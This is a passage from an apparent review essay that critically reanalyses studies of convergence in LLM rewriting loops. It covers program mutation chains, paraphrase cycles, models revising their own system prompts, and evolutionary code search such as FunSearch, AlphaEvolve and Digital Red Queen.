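| Instruction | Programs, first experiment (1 chain) | Programs, mean of 30 chains | Skeletons, first experiment (1 chain) | Skeletons, mean of 30 chains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 162 | 269 | 86 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 50 | 52 | 7 | 6 |
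| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 55 | 44 | 19 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 33 | 52 | 1 | 1.7 |

With the exploratory instruction, the model explored about as widely as random subtree mutation, so the narrowing depends on the instruction as well as the model.

The first row also shows that a single chain can be misleading, since the one in the first experiment visited 107 fewer programs than the later average. Gurkan and colleagues describe the repeats as highly consistent because the 95% confidence bands around the averages are narrow. Those bands show how precisely 30 chains estimate the average. Individual chains vary much more, because their standard deviation is about 5.5 times the standard error of an average of 30.

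### Differences between models

The third experiment ran the same four instructions on seven model settings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, again starting from the medium program. In its narrowest chain, Claude Sonnet 4 visited 6 programs and never changed the skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on reached 301 programs and 225 skeletons, more skeletons than subtree mutation reached.

Each model ran only one chain per instruction, which is too few to rank models with similar results. But the order of the models stayed much the same across the four instructions, and the gap between 1 skeleton and 225 is far larger than the variation among repeats would suggest. Both models tested with and without reasoning explored more with it. Gurkan and colleagues also suggest that smaller models narrow more, but this fits the results less well, because the most extreme chain came from Claude Sonnet 4,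 not the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

GPT-5 Mini without reasoning broke the language's rules so often that the experimenters allowed it 15 retries per step and used GPT-5.1 instead if all of them failed. Some of the variety in its chains may come from the retries or from GPT-5.1, which complicates the comparison.

### Why rewriting goes in circles

Gurkan and colleagues drew each chain as a graph, with a point for every program and an arrow for every change, to see how the chains repeated themselves. At the level of exact programs, cycles averaged 3.4 to 5.6 steps, depending on the instruction, and two-step cycles were common. In one chain, the model tried a series of different programs and then spent most of the 300 steps alternating between the same two. Under two of the instructions, nearly every cycle at the skeleton level was one step long, meaning the model changed a detail and left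 the structure alone.

Ordinary prose behaves in a similar way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row, each time working from the previous paraphrase. Each version tended to resemble the one from two steps earlier. They measured this with

τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2))

where T(i) is the text after i rounds and d is the edit distance between two texts, scaled so that 0 means identical. GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. A text that had simply stopped changing would also score close to 1, but the distances between all pairs of versions show a clear alternation between odd and even rounds.

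The form of the task may explain this. A paraphrase has to differ from the text in the prompt, and the version before that text is a likely output that meets this condition. When Wang and colleagues showed the model the last two versions instead of one, it fell into cycles of three. The prompts in the program chains also contained only the current version, so the same thing may be happening there. If so, showing the model more earlier versions would make the cycles longer but might not end them.

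The paraphrase cycles persisted when the experimenters switched randomly between four prompts or alternated between four models. However, the experiment did include a kind of selection, because in each round the model produced ten candidates and only the one it rated most probable went on to the next round. Picking a candidate at random instead weakened the cycles. A search that always keeps the answer a model rates most probable should therefore narrow more than one that samples freely.

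Both groups of researchers use the term "attractors" for the forms that a chain returns to, though the program chains sometimes left theirs. In the appendix, Gurkan and colleagues compare every pair of steps within a chain and find that some chains stayed among a few near-identical programs for dozens of steps, jumped to a very different program, and then got stuck again.

How often such jumps happen determines whether early accidents last. The next program depends only on the current one, so the earlier formula for an agent that switches between two editing methods applies here too. With two equally attractive regions and a chance p of jumping at each step, the chance of being in the starting region after 300 steps is

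0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2p)^300

If p is 0.02, this is 50%, and the chain's state no longer depends on where it started. If p is 0.001, it is 77%. Either chain would look stuck for long stretches, and nobody has published the jump rates needed to tell them apart.

### Whether separate chains reach the same forms

The results of Gurkan and colleagues are strong evidence that individual chains narrow under most instructions, but their published data do not establish that different chains narrow to the same programs. The counts, cycles and distances are all measured within a single chain. One plot in the appendix shows all 120 repeated chains, and chains with the same instruction form groups. But the axes are numbers of programs and skeletons, so chains that are close together on the plot may have almost nothing in common.

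In the first experiment, five different requests for small changes each produced exactly four programs and two skeletons from the small starting program. The four programs may well have been the same in all five chains, but the counts would be identical if the chains had shared only the starting program.

Some chains certainly ended with the same structure because they started with it and never left it. The program counts must include the starting program, since GPT-5 Mini's count is 301 after 300 steps, so a chain with one skeleton kept its original structure. Under the "small mutation" instruction, chains averaged 1.7 skeletons, which means that at least eight of the 30 never changed structure.

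That instruction probably led to different endings from different starting programs. The medium program is a WHILE loop with several other statements inside it, and the chain that started from it in the first experiment never changed its skeleton. The small program is the single action MOVE_FORWARD, and the chain that started from it visited three skeletons. To reach the same skeleton as the medium program's chain, it would have had to build the medium program's whole structure in at most two new skeletons. The experiment's code is public, so researchers could test this by rerunning the chains and measuring how many late skeletons chains share when they start from the same program and when they start from different ones.

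Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, did compare the endings of separate runs, but with pictures rather than programs. An image generator drew a picture from a text, and a second model described the picture in at most 50 words. That description became the text for the next picture. They chose 100 starting texts to be as different as possible and ran each at seven temperature settings, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each. A clustering method sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, such as lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. One run began with a prime minister reading strategy documents and ended in a luxurious red room.

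The number 12 is approximate. When Hintze and colleagues clustered each temperature separately, they found between 14 and 20 groups among 100 endings. If these groups were sharply separate, adding the other 600 endings could not have reduced their number. The method also has to put every ending in some group, and it might have found groups among the starting texts too. Still, many of the final pictures are visibly alike, which is better evidence of convergence between runs than any count of forms within one run.

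Even so, the runs ended with several different motifs, and a chance event early in a run could decide which one it reached. Seven runs began from each starting text, so comparing their endings would help show whether the starting text determines the motif. The shared instruction to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may also have drawn the runs towards dramatic scenery.

To vary the starting point with ordinary code, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, made two altered copies of each of 230 Java files, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. GPT-5.1 then rewrote every version five times, at temperature 0, to make it more readable. In the original files, the first round left 45% of lines unchanged and the fifth left 92%. This extends the evidence of narrowing to a widely used language and a larger model. But a request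 for readability gives the model a goal, and it may reasonably stop once the code is readable. When the prompt stressed variable names, the model kept renaming things in about a fifth of the lines.

Peitek and colleagues also conclude that the three versions of each file converge on similar code, but their similarity scores give little support for this. The score for the original and the copy without comments fell from 0.98 to about 0.87, while the scores for the pairs that involved meaningless names rose only from 0.85 to about 0.87. The three scores ended close together mainly because the most similar pair grew less alike.

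The structural averages are more favourable to convergence. All three versions went from 3.1 methods per file to about 6, and from 56 lines of code to about 73. As with the skeleton counts, though, the model may have divided the code in different places even where the numbers match.

### Structure and behaviour

A program's skeleton is also a poor guide to its behaviour. In the example program, replacing TURN_RIGHT with MOVE_FORWARD keeps the skeleton but makes the agent walk into hazards. Adding a NOT to the IF test and swapping its two actions changes the skeleton but not the behaviour. A chain could therefore produce many different behaviours without leaving one skeleton, or visit a hundred skeletons and produce only a few behaviours.

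Programs under selection can also converge at one level but not the other. Gurkan and colleagues cite Digital Red Queen, an experiment in which competing programs grew alike in behaviour but not in code. They did not run their own programs on a grid. Running the programs from the 120 repeated chains this way would show how much variety in behaviour remained, and whether separate chains shared any of it.

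## Models that rewrite their own system prompts without an external score

Gurkan and colleagues accepted every valid change to a program, so their chains involved no selection. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Oleg Stroganov had six models each write and revise their own system prompt, the text that a chat model reads before a conversation begins. Each model decided which revisions to keep and when to stop, without an outside score. Anything that separate runs have in common must therefore come from the models or from the shared instructions and tools.

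The paper's "convergence" means stopping, not that separate runs ended with similar prompts.

### The loop

Every run began with an empty system prompt. In each round, the model read the current prompt and wrote a draft of a new one. It then tested the draft in conversations with another copy of the same model, which used the draft as its system prompt, and wrote down what it found. It then committed the draft as the next version, abandoned it and tried again, or declared the work finished. After each commit, it left a handover message for the next round. Stroganov normally capped runs at 20 versions.

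The three instructions were "freedom", which gave the model no goal; "happiness", which asked it to create a happier version of itself; and "improvement", which asked for a better version and let the model define "better". All three allowed the model to stop early. Each model ran three times under each instruction, for a total of 54 runs.

Some models rejected far more of their drafts than others. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72%, while GPT-4o rejected fewer than 4%, so GPT-4o's runs were close to the program chains.

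### Which models stopped

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | All runs that stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% |

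The two Claude models stopped in all 18 of their runs, in 14 of them after at most three versions. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and it still had not stopped.

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the instruction. Much of this result comes from the Claude models. The other four models stopped in 9 of 12 freedom runs, 3 of 12 happiness runs and 1 of 12 improvement runs, so for them the instruction mattered at least as much as the model. Each model had three runs per instruction, so one different outcome would change its stopping rate for that instruction by 33 percentage points.

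Some of the runs that never stopped may only have been slow to finish. Grok-4 marked one of its happiness runs as finished at version 20, which was the cap. All three of its improvement runs ended early, at version 18 or 19, because they hit the limit on the model's input length.

All three of Sonnet's happiness runs stopped, but their final prompts ranged from 8 to 203 words. The shortest was "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

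### What happened in the longer runs

GPT-4o's 101-version run narrowed in much the same way as the program chains. Its prompt settled at 200 to 300 words, and GPT-4o kept replacing words but often left the structure alone. Between versions 49 and 50, for example, it kept all eight sections in place and changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic". Grok-4's improvement runs narrowed differently, with the model keeping nearly all of the previous text and often adding only one item to a list, such as "health literacy".

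In its happiness runs, Gemini-3 Pro gave itself a series of named personas, each of which criticised the one before. In the first run, the Gardener appeared at versions 5, 11, 15 and 20 (the last), and the Prism, the Resonator and the Weaver recurred in between. The second run ended with a prompt about "Resonance" and the third with "The Stellar Prism". Both resemble personas from the first run's cycle, which a comparison of the final prompts alone would not show. The three runs may therefore have been moving among the same few personas, with the cap of 20 versions stopping each at a different point.

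One of Grok-4's three happiness runs may show path dependence. It renamed the model "Lumen" in its first version and had not gone back to Grok when it stopped at version 6. The other two runs kept the name Grok to the end. Five versions after the renaming are too few to tell whether the model would ever have reversed it.

### Whether the changes were improvements

Stroganov also checked whether the changes in the improvement runs made the models' answers better. For each change in a sample, he had the model answer a test question it had written, once under the old prompt and once under the new one. The same model, running on the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced which. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a verdict counted only if both judgements agreed. The audit left out Gemini-3 Pro, which was no longer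 available.

| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Verdict changed with order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The Claude models appear to do best here, but nine of their eleven wins came from comparing their first prompt with no prompt. Only six of their comparisons tested later changes, of which two were better, two were worse and two were undecided. Across all five models, the first prompt beat no prompt in 9 of 16 comparisons.

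Stroganov concludes from GPT-4o's row that its rewriting did not change its answers. But a judge guessing at random would agree with itself about half the time, and would reverse itself in all 20 comparisons only about once in a million tries. GPT-4o must have been choosing almost entirely by position, and a judge that does so will also miss real differences. A fairer test would have a different model or a person judge the same answers.

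GPT-5.1's result is more informative because in blind comparisons it picked the old prompt more than twice as often as the new one, although it had chosen to commit every one of these changes. None of the 631 notes and explanations from the improvement runs mentions that a difference between two versions might be chance variation in a single test. Selection in this loop was evidently weak, so if the final prompts resemble one another, the models' habits are a more likely reason than the prompts' success.

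### Values that appear in every model's prompts

Stroganov had Claude Sonnet 4.5 split the first and final prompts of all 54 runs into statements and name the value each expressed. Keyword rules then sorted these labels into 21 groups. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model. All three were already present in the first prompts, so the later rounds did not introduce them.

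The apparent convergence across models depends on how broadly the groups are defined. GPT-4o rarely used the words "honest" or "truth", but it qualifies for the honesty group because that group also includes accuracy and transparency. Helpfulness appeared in four of GPT-4o's nine runs, one too few to make the list.

The shared instructions may also have contributed. All three describe the task as exploring something, which could encourage any model to write about curiosity. Claude, one of the six models in the study, also produced the labels, so they may reflect how it interprets a prompt. Comparing them with labels from a different model, or from people, would show how much the choice of labeler matters.

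### How much the final prompts overlap

The analysis most relevant to convergence between runs uses a simpler measure. Stroganov defined 14 families of value words, recorded which families occurred in each final prompt, and calculated the Jaccard overlap for every pair of runs.

| Pairs of final prompts | Number of pairs | Average overlap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model | 216 | 0.587 |
| Different models | 1,215 | 0.476 |

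He tested the difference by shuffling the model labels across the 54 runs 5,000 times. The shuffled labels gave an average same-model overlap of 0.493, and the actual overlap was 12.3 standard deviations higher (p < 0.001). The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small. If two prompts each contain nine families, sharing six of them gives an overlap of 0.50 and sharing seven gives 0.64, so the gap of 0.11 is equivalent to less than one extra shared family.

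Most of the same-model pairs are not true repeats. Each model's nine runs form 36 pairs, and the two runs had the same instruction in only nine of them. The figure of 0.587 therefore mostly reflects comparisons between runs of the same model under different instructions. Analyzing the 54 pairs with matching instructions separately would show how closely repeated runs agree, and their overlap could well be higher.

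We can't tell whether the overlap of 0.476 between different models exceeds chance without knowing how many of the 14 families a typical prompt contains. Two prompts that each contained nine families at random would overlap by about 0.48 on average, almost exactly the observed value. With eight families each, they would overlap by about 0.41, and the observed value would be above chance.

Prompt length probably explains part of the difference between models. GPT-5.1 had the highest overlap among its own runs, at 0.77, and Sonnet had the lowest, at 0.28. GPT-5.1 also wrote the longest prompts, sometimes more than 2,000 words, and a prompt that long will mention most of the families whatever its main concerns are. Sonnet's eight-word prompt can mention only a few, which limits its overlap with any longer prompt. Keyword matching also adds errors. The safety family includes any word that contains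 "harm", so a Grok-4 prompt about "resilient harmony" counts as mentioning safety.

### Where the values came from

Stroganov also questioned five of the models about their values with no system prompt and no rewriting loop. He scored their answers with the same word families and compared them with the final prompts. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers. The margins were 0.17 for GPT-4o, 0.15 for Opus, 0.07 for both Sonnet and GPT-5.1, and 0.03 for Grok-4. If each margin had been equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would have been positive about 3% of the time.

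This suggests that the models mostly wrote down what they already tended to say. The result cannot show how much of that tendency comes from training, because providers may add hidden instructions even when the visible system prompt is empty. These instructions would have affected both the plain answers and the 54 runs.

None of these measures shows how the models behave. Running all 54 final prompts on one model with the same questions would show whether they produce similar behaviour. Running each prompt on several models would show how much its effect depends on the model that wrote it.

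### Agents with no task

Model-specific patterns of behavior also appear in agents that have nothing to improve. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each with a system prompt telling them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each agent ran for ten cycles. It could store notes in memory and message a human operator, and its closing note from one cycle became part of its input for the next.

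Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project, such as designing an algorithm inspired by ants. In four, it ran experiments on itself, and in the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all three runs each, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all three of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro split their runs between self-experiments and philosophy, and Grok 4 showed each pattern once.

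By these labels, 11 of the 18 pairs of runs from the same model match (61%), compared with 37 of the 135 pairs from different models (27%). The gap is wider than the one in Stroganov's value vocabulary, but the categories are very broad. For example, one GPT-5 run refined a series of designs and another built a knowledge-management system, and both count as projects. Szeider also drew the categories from the same runs they describe, which tends to make the patterns look cleaner than they would in new runs.

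The sampling temperature was also low, between 0 and 0.2, compared with 1.0 in Stroganov's experiment. This should make repeated runs agree more, but Grok 4 produced three different patterns at temperature 0. Hosted models can vary slightly even at that setting, and the operator's replies could also have differed between runs. Small early differences may have made these runs diverge, but ten cycles are too few to tell whether the divergence would have lasted.

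### Similar answers from different models

In other experiments, different models gave similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

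These numbers look high partly because they are compared with randomly paired answers, mostly to different prompts, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic and some vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and looked at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

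Counting ideas directly gives clearer evidence that models produce the same ones. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original 43. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, and nobody has a reliable set of human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, so the models may only be reproducing a common human choice.

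### How shared ideas and distinctive habits fit together

Models that agree this much can still be easy to tell apart. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that identified with 97.1% accuracy which of five chat models had written a text, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed high when the experimenters controlled the length and format of the answers.

These findings are compatible because a classifier needs only small, consistent differences, while an average similarity score mostly reflects what the texts share. Suppose two models each compare time to a river in 80% of their answers. If they answer independently, both will use the comparison in 64% of pairs. Suppose also that one model opens 90% of its answers with "Time is" and the other only 10%. A classifier that sees only the opening words will then identify the right model 90% of the time.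 A few more differences in wording like this would make identification nearly certain without making the ideas any more different.

One measurement by Jiang and colleagues shows both effects. For each prompt, they pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, found the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. It would have been 1 if each model produced only its own kind of answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would have been about 22 if the answers did not depend on which model wrote them.

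Stroganov's runs fit this pattern. The models tended to name the same few values but differed greatly in when they stopped, how much they wrote and how they arranged it. In a self-improvement system, different models might similarly propose the same broad strategy but implement it in different code.

Agreement between different models is therefore weak evidence that the scoring task caused a similarity. Researchers would need to compare unscored rewrites with scored runs, as suggested for STOP, separately for each model.

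The unscored rewrites would need the same instructions as the scored runs, because wording affects how often models produce the same ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, so the new wording mainly spread answers more evenly across ideas the models already produced.

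## Repeated runs of evolutionary code search

Different models often come up with the same ideas before anyone has scored them. In evolutionary code search, a model rewrites a program that solves an outside problem, such as a geometry puzzle, and the search software scores each version. The search software itself stays the same. Some of these runs cost less than $50, so researchers have repeated them far more often than runs of self-rewriting coding agents.

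### How FunSearch works

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, set the pattern for most later searches of this kind. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three on a line, where lines can wrap around from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the size of the largest cap set is unknown.

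The model writes only a function that gives each point a priority. A fixed program starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The starting version of the function gives every point the same priority. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, followed by the header of a new version for the model to complete. The system then runs the new function and records the size of the cap set it produces.

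FunSearch divides its stored programs into islands, which are separate subpopulations that all begin with the same program. Both functions in a prompt come from one island, and the new function goes back to that island. Every four hours, the system empties the half of the islands whose best programs have the lowest scores. It restarts each of them with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

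Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have the same score on every test input. It first picks a group, favouring high scores, and then a program from that group, favouring short ones. Having a hundred equivalent copies therefore doesn't make a design more likely to be picked, which removes much of the advantage that an early leader has in a Pólya urn.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare each island to a small, separate experiment. This is accurate only until the first reset. After that, half the islands descend from programs in the other half, so ten islands in one run are much weaker evidence than ten separate runs.

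### Feature archives, novelty filters and AlphaEvolve

Later systems often sort programs by what they do. MAP-Elites, a widely used method, divides programs into cells by measured features and keeps only the best program in each. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, for example, uses a 4 × 4 grid. One axis measures how quickly a heuristic produces an estimate, and the other measures how well its estimates guide the search. A slow heuristic that gives good guidance doesn't have to compete with a fast, crude one, so both can become parents.

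A novelty filter screens programs before the system spends time testing them. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that Lange, Imajuku and Cetin introduced in 2025, converts each new program into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of stored programs. If the new program is too similar to a stored one, the system can reject it. The filter compares text, so it catches near-copies more reliably than it catches old methods rewritten in new code.

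All these methods maintain variety within a run, but they do not necessarily make separate runs differ more from each other. If every run has to fill the same sixteen cells, the runs may end with more similar archives than they would without that requirement.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies FunSearch's basic loop to larger programs. It can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, while FunSearch rewrites a single function of up to about twenty lines. It needs thousands of model outputs instead of millions.

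Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. When they only wanted a good construction, they used a "search mode" in which the model writes programs that look for one. Each program starts from the best construction the run has found so far, searches for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and is scored on the best construction it finds.

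In search mode, a program's score depends on the history of the run. A program that searches widely does well early in a run but may achieve nothing later, when only fine adjustments still help. Two runs that have reached different constructions may therefore score the same program differently. The final program may also be useless without the construction it started from, so a test for convergence should compare the constructions as well as the programs.

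### How often FunSearch reached its record

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the eight-dimensional cap-set search 140 times. Only four runs (2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 7%) found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. At that rate, a laboratory that ran the search three times would have a 92% chance of missing the record, and it would need 104 runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

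Other problems gave much more consistent results. Admissible sets are collections of vectors that show how to combine small cap sets into large ones. In one version of the search for these sets, 60% of runs found one of the maximum possible size. All the runs on admissible sets improved on an earlier bound for how fast cap sets can grow with dimension.

These rates measure agreement in score. They don't show whether any of the 136 runs that missed the cap-set record would have found it with more time.

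Online bin packing, in which a program puts items of different sizes into bins as they arrive, provides some evidence of convergence in strategy. The search started from best fit, a rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. Several of the evolved rules changed it in the same way. They use the fullest bin only when the item fits very tightly, and otherwise usually pick a bin that will have more space left. This avoids leaving gaps too small for any later item.

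The main text does not give the number of runs that found this rule. The rule is a small change from best fit, so the shared starting program probably made it easier to find. The scoring task is also a plausible reason the search found it, because the rule works well and the evolved heuristics beat the standard ones in every run.

### What AlphaEvolve's runs had in common

Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve many times on one problem, which is to spread a function's overlap with its own shifted mirror image as evenly as possible. They averaged 100 runs with two parallel threads, 40 with five, 20 with ten and 10 with twenty. Runs with more threads reached good scores sooner but used more model calls in total. They also compared 50 runs with a cheap model to 20 with an expensive one, and the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. These comparisons show how quickly runs reach a score,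 but not whether they reach it with similar programs.

For a problem called Young's inequality, Georgiev and colleagues do describe the programs. The task is to find two functions that make a certain ratio as large as possible, and the answer is a pair of bell curves whose widths are in the right proportion. AlphaEvolve consistently took the same three steps:

1. It proposed two identical bell curves.
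2. It gave them adjustable heights and widths.
3. It added a loop to tune these numbers, in most runs by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves them in the direction that improves the score.

The runs converged in strategy, even taking the steps in the same order. However, mathematicians have known for decades that bell curves are the answer, and Georgiev and colleagues suggest that AlphaEvolve may have recognised the problem from its scoring function. If so, the runs agreed largely because the model had learned the solution in training.

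The search did less well when the model did not appear to recognise the problem. For the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, the best possible value is about 1.5675. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 in search mode. When it had to find a general pattern instead, it stayed at 1.5 until it received hints, which raised the result to about 1.533.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one. They suggest that the cheap model's ideas were usually worse but more varied. Using two models should therefore make a run less likely to keep returning to the approach that one model proposes most often.

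### How hints and supplied code steer a search

The wording of the prompt could determine which strategy AlphaEvolve found. In one version of the Kakeya needle problem, the program has to slide thin triangles sideways so that together they cover as little area as possible. Georgiev and colleagues asked for a short program that works for any number of triangles. AlphaEvolve first spaced the triangles evenly and then adjusted them. When the researchers discouraged this in the prompt, it tried other spacings, including some based on geometric progressions. For large numbers of triangles, neither approach did as well as Uri Keich's construction, which sets each triangle's position from the binary digits of its index. After the researchers suggested this construction as inspiration in the prompt, AlphaEvolve produced programs that manipulated binary digits in a similar way.

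A hint could help even if it named no method. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. On a q × q grid, where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without saying how. It immediately found sets that left out on the order of q^(3/2) points, and eventually found several different constructions that matched the known result. If q is 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000, ignoring constant factors.

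They also found that experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users. The search tends to make the most of the advice it is given while keeping the basic idea, so giving several runs the same expert prompt can make their results agree.

Supplied code had a similar effect in a problem about difference bases, which are sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The standard measure is the square of the set's size divided by n, and lower is better. AlphaEvolve could not beat the best known value of 2.6571 by itself, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers showed it code for a classical construction called a Singer difference set. This single example is not a controlled test, because it does not compare repeated runs from different starting programs.

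### Blank and established starting programs

The study of planning heuristics makes that comparison by starting its search from either the "blind" heuristic or FF. FF simplifies the planning problem so that actions never undo anything. For example, a robot that moves from one room to another counts as being in both. FF solves this easier problem and uses the number of actions in the solution to estimate how far away the goal is.

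The nine blind runs scored from 0.528 to 0.606 and the nine FF runs from 0.543 to 0.586, with three blind runs beating every FF run. This is only weak evidence that a blank start is better, because if the starting program made no difference, the three best of the 18 runs would all be blind runs about 10% of the time. The scores also depended on computing speed, and some later iterations ran on busier computers after the experimenters ran out of credit for model calls.

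The starting program had a clearer effect on strategy. The strongest program from an FF start gives the same estimates as FF but calculates them faster. FF could already solve the training problems, so the easiest way to raise the score was to save time. Runs from the blind start had more room to change. One produced a heuristic based on graphs of how each part of the problem can change, and another rediscovered FF and added penalties for conflicting actions and unmet goals. On 720 unseen problems, this improved version of FF solved 368, the strongest program from the FF start solved 352, and FF itself solved 350.

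The prompt in the blind run did not include FF, and the researchers conclude that the model had memorised the algorithm. Two runs with very different starting programs reached the same basic strategy, probably because the models had already learned it. It then scored well because it worked. A starting program can keep a search near one strategy, but starting from a blank program does not make the search independent of what people have already invented.

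### Competing programs in Digital Red Queen

The planning study compares 18 runs mainly by score. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, made 96 runs and measured how similar the programs were in behaviour and code. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors share one computer's memory and compete to crash one another. A warrior can overwrite any part of the memory, including its opponents' code.

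Each run starts with a different human-written warrior. In the first round, the system uses GPT-4.1 mini and a MAP-Elites archive to evolve a warrior that beats the starting one. In the next round, it evolves a warrior to beat both earlier ones, and each later round adds the latest winner to the list of opponents. Kumar and colleagues also tested shorter lists that kept only the most recent winners.

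To measure behaviour, the researchers had each evolved warrior fight 317 human-written warriors and recorded its score in every duel. Each duel is worth two points, spread evenly over its length, and the warriors alive at each moment split that moment's points equally. A warrior that destroys its opponent halfway through earns 1.5 points, and the opponent earns 0.5. The 317 scores form a profile of the warrior's performance against different kinds of opponent. To measure code, they converted each warrior's source text into an embedding.

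Over successive rounds, the performance profiles from separate runs became more alike, while the variation in the embeddings stayed about the same. The convergence in behaviour was weak and did not appear in every run. According to the fitted curve, full convergence would take exponentially many rounds.

Selection could produce this pattern because it acts only on the results of battles. In the first round, each of the 96 runs has a different opponent, so selection favours different specialists. In a related experiment, warriors evolved against a single opponent beat or tied only 28% of human-written warriors on average. In later rounds, a warrior has to beat a whole list of opponents, and designs that beat one varied list are likely to do well against another. The code for these designs can still vary, because versions that fight equally well are equally likely to survive. For example, warriors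 can copy themselves around the memory using different instructions, constants and labels.

The shared model is another possible cause. All 96 runs used GPT-4.1 mini with the same instructions, so they might have moved towards the kind of warrior it tends to write. But in that case the code would probably have become more alike too. Kumar and colleagues could use the embeddings to predict moderately well how many human-written warriors a program would beat or tie (R² = 0.44), so the embeddings contain some information about function. They may also reflect comments and names that have no effect on a battle, which could hide some similarity in the working code.

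Because behaviour is measured by scores, warriors can also appear to converge just because they all get better. Suppose each warrior wins a random half of its duels, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as 0. The variance between warriors' scores against any given opponent is 0.25. If all the warriors improve until they win a random 80%, the variance falls to 0.16, although they have nothing in common except being better. If they start by winning less than half their duels, improvement raises the variance at first. Researchers could check how much of a change in variance comes from improvement alone by shuffling each warrior's results among opponents and comparing the variance before and after shuffling.

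The profiles also don't show which strategy a warrior uses. Two warriors might beat the same opponents, one by copying itself and the other by "bombing", or scattering instructions that crash any program that runs them. Kumar and colleagues give examples of evolved warriors with varied strategies. The experiment therefore supports a weak form of convergence in behaviour, but it doesn't show that the runs converged on a single strategy.

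### Code and behaviour in LLaMEA

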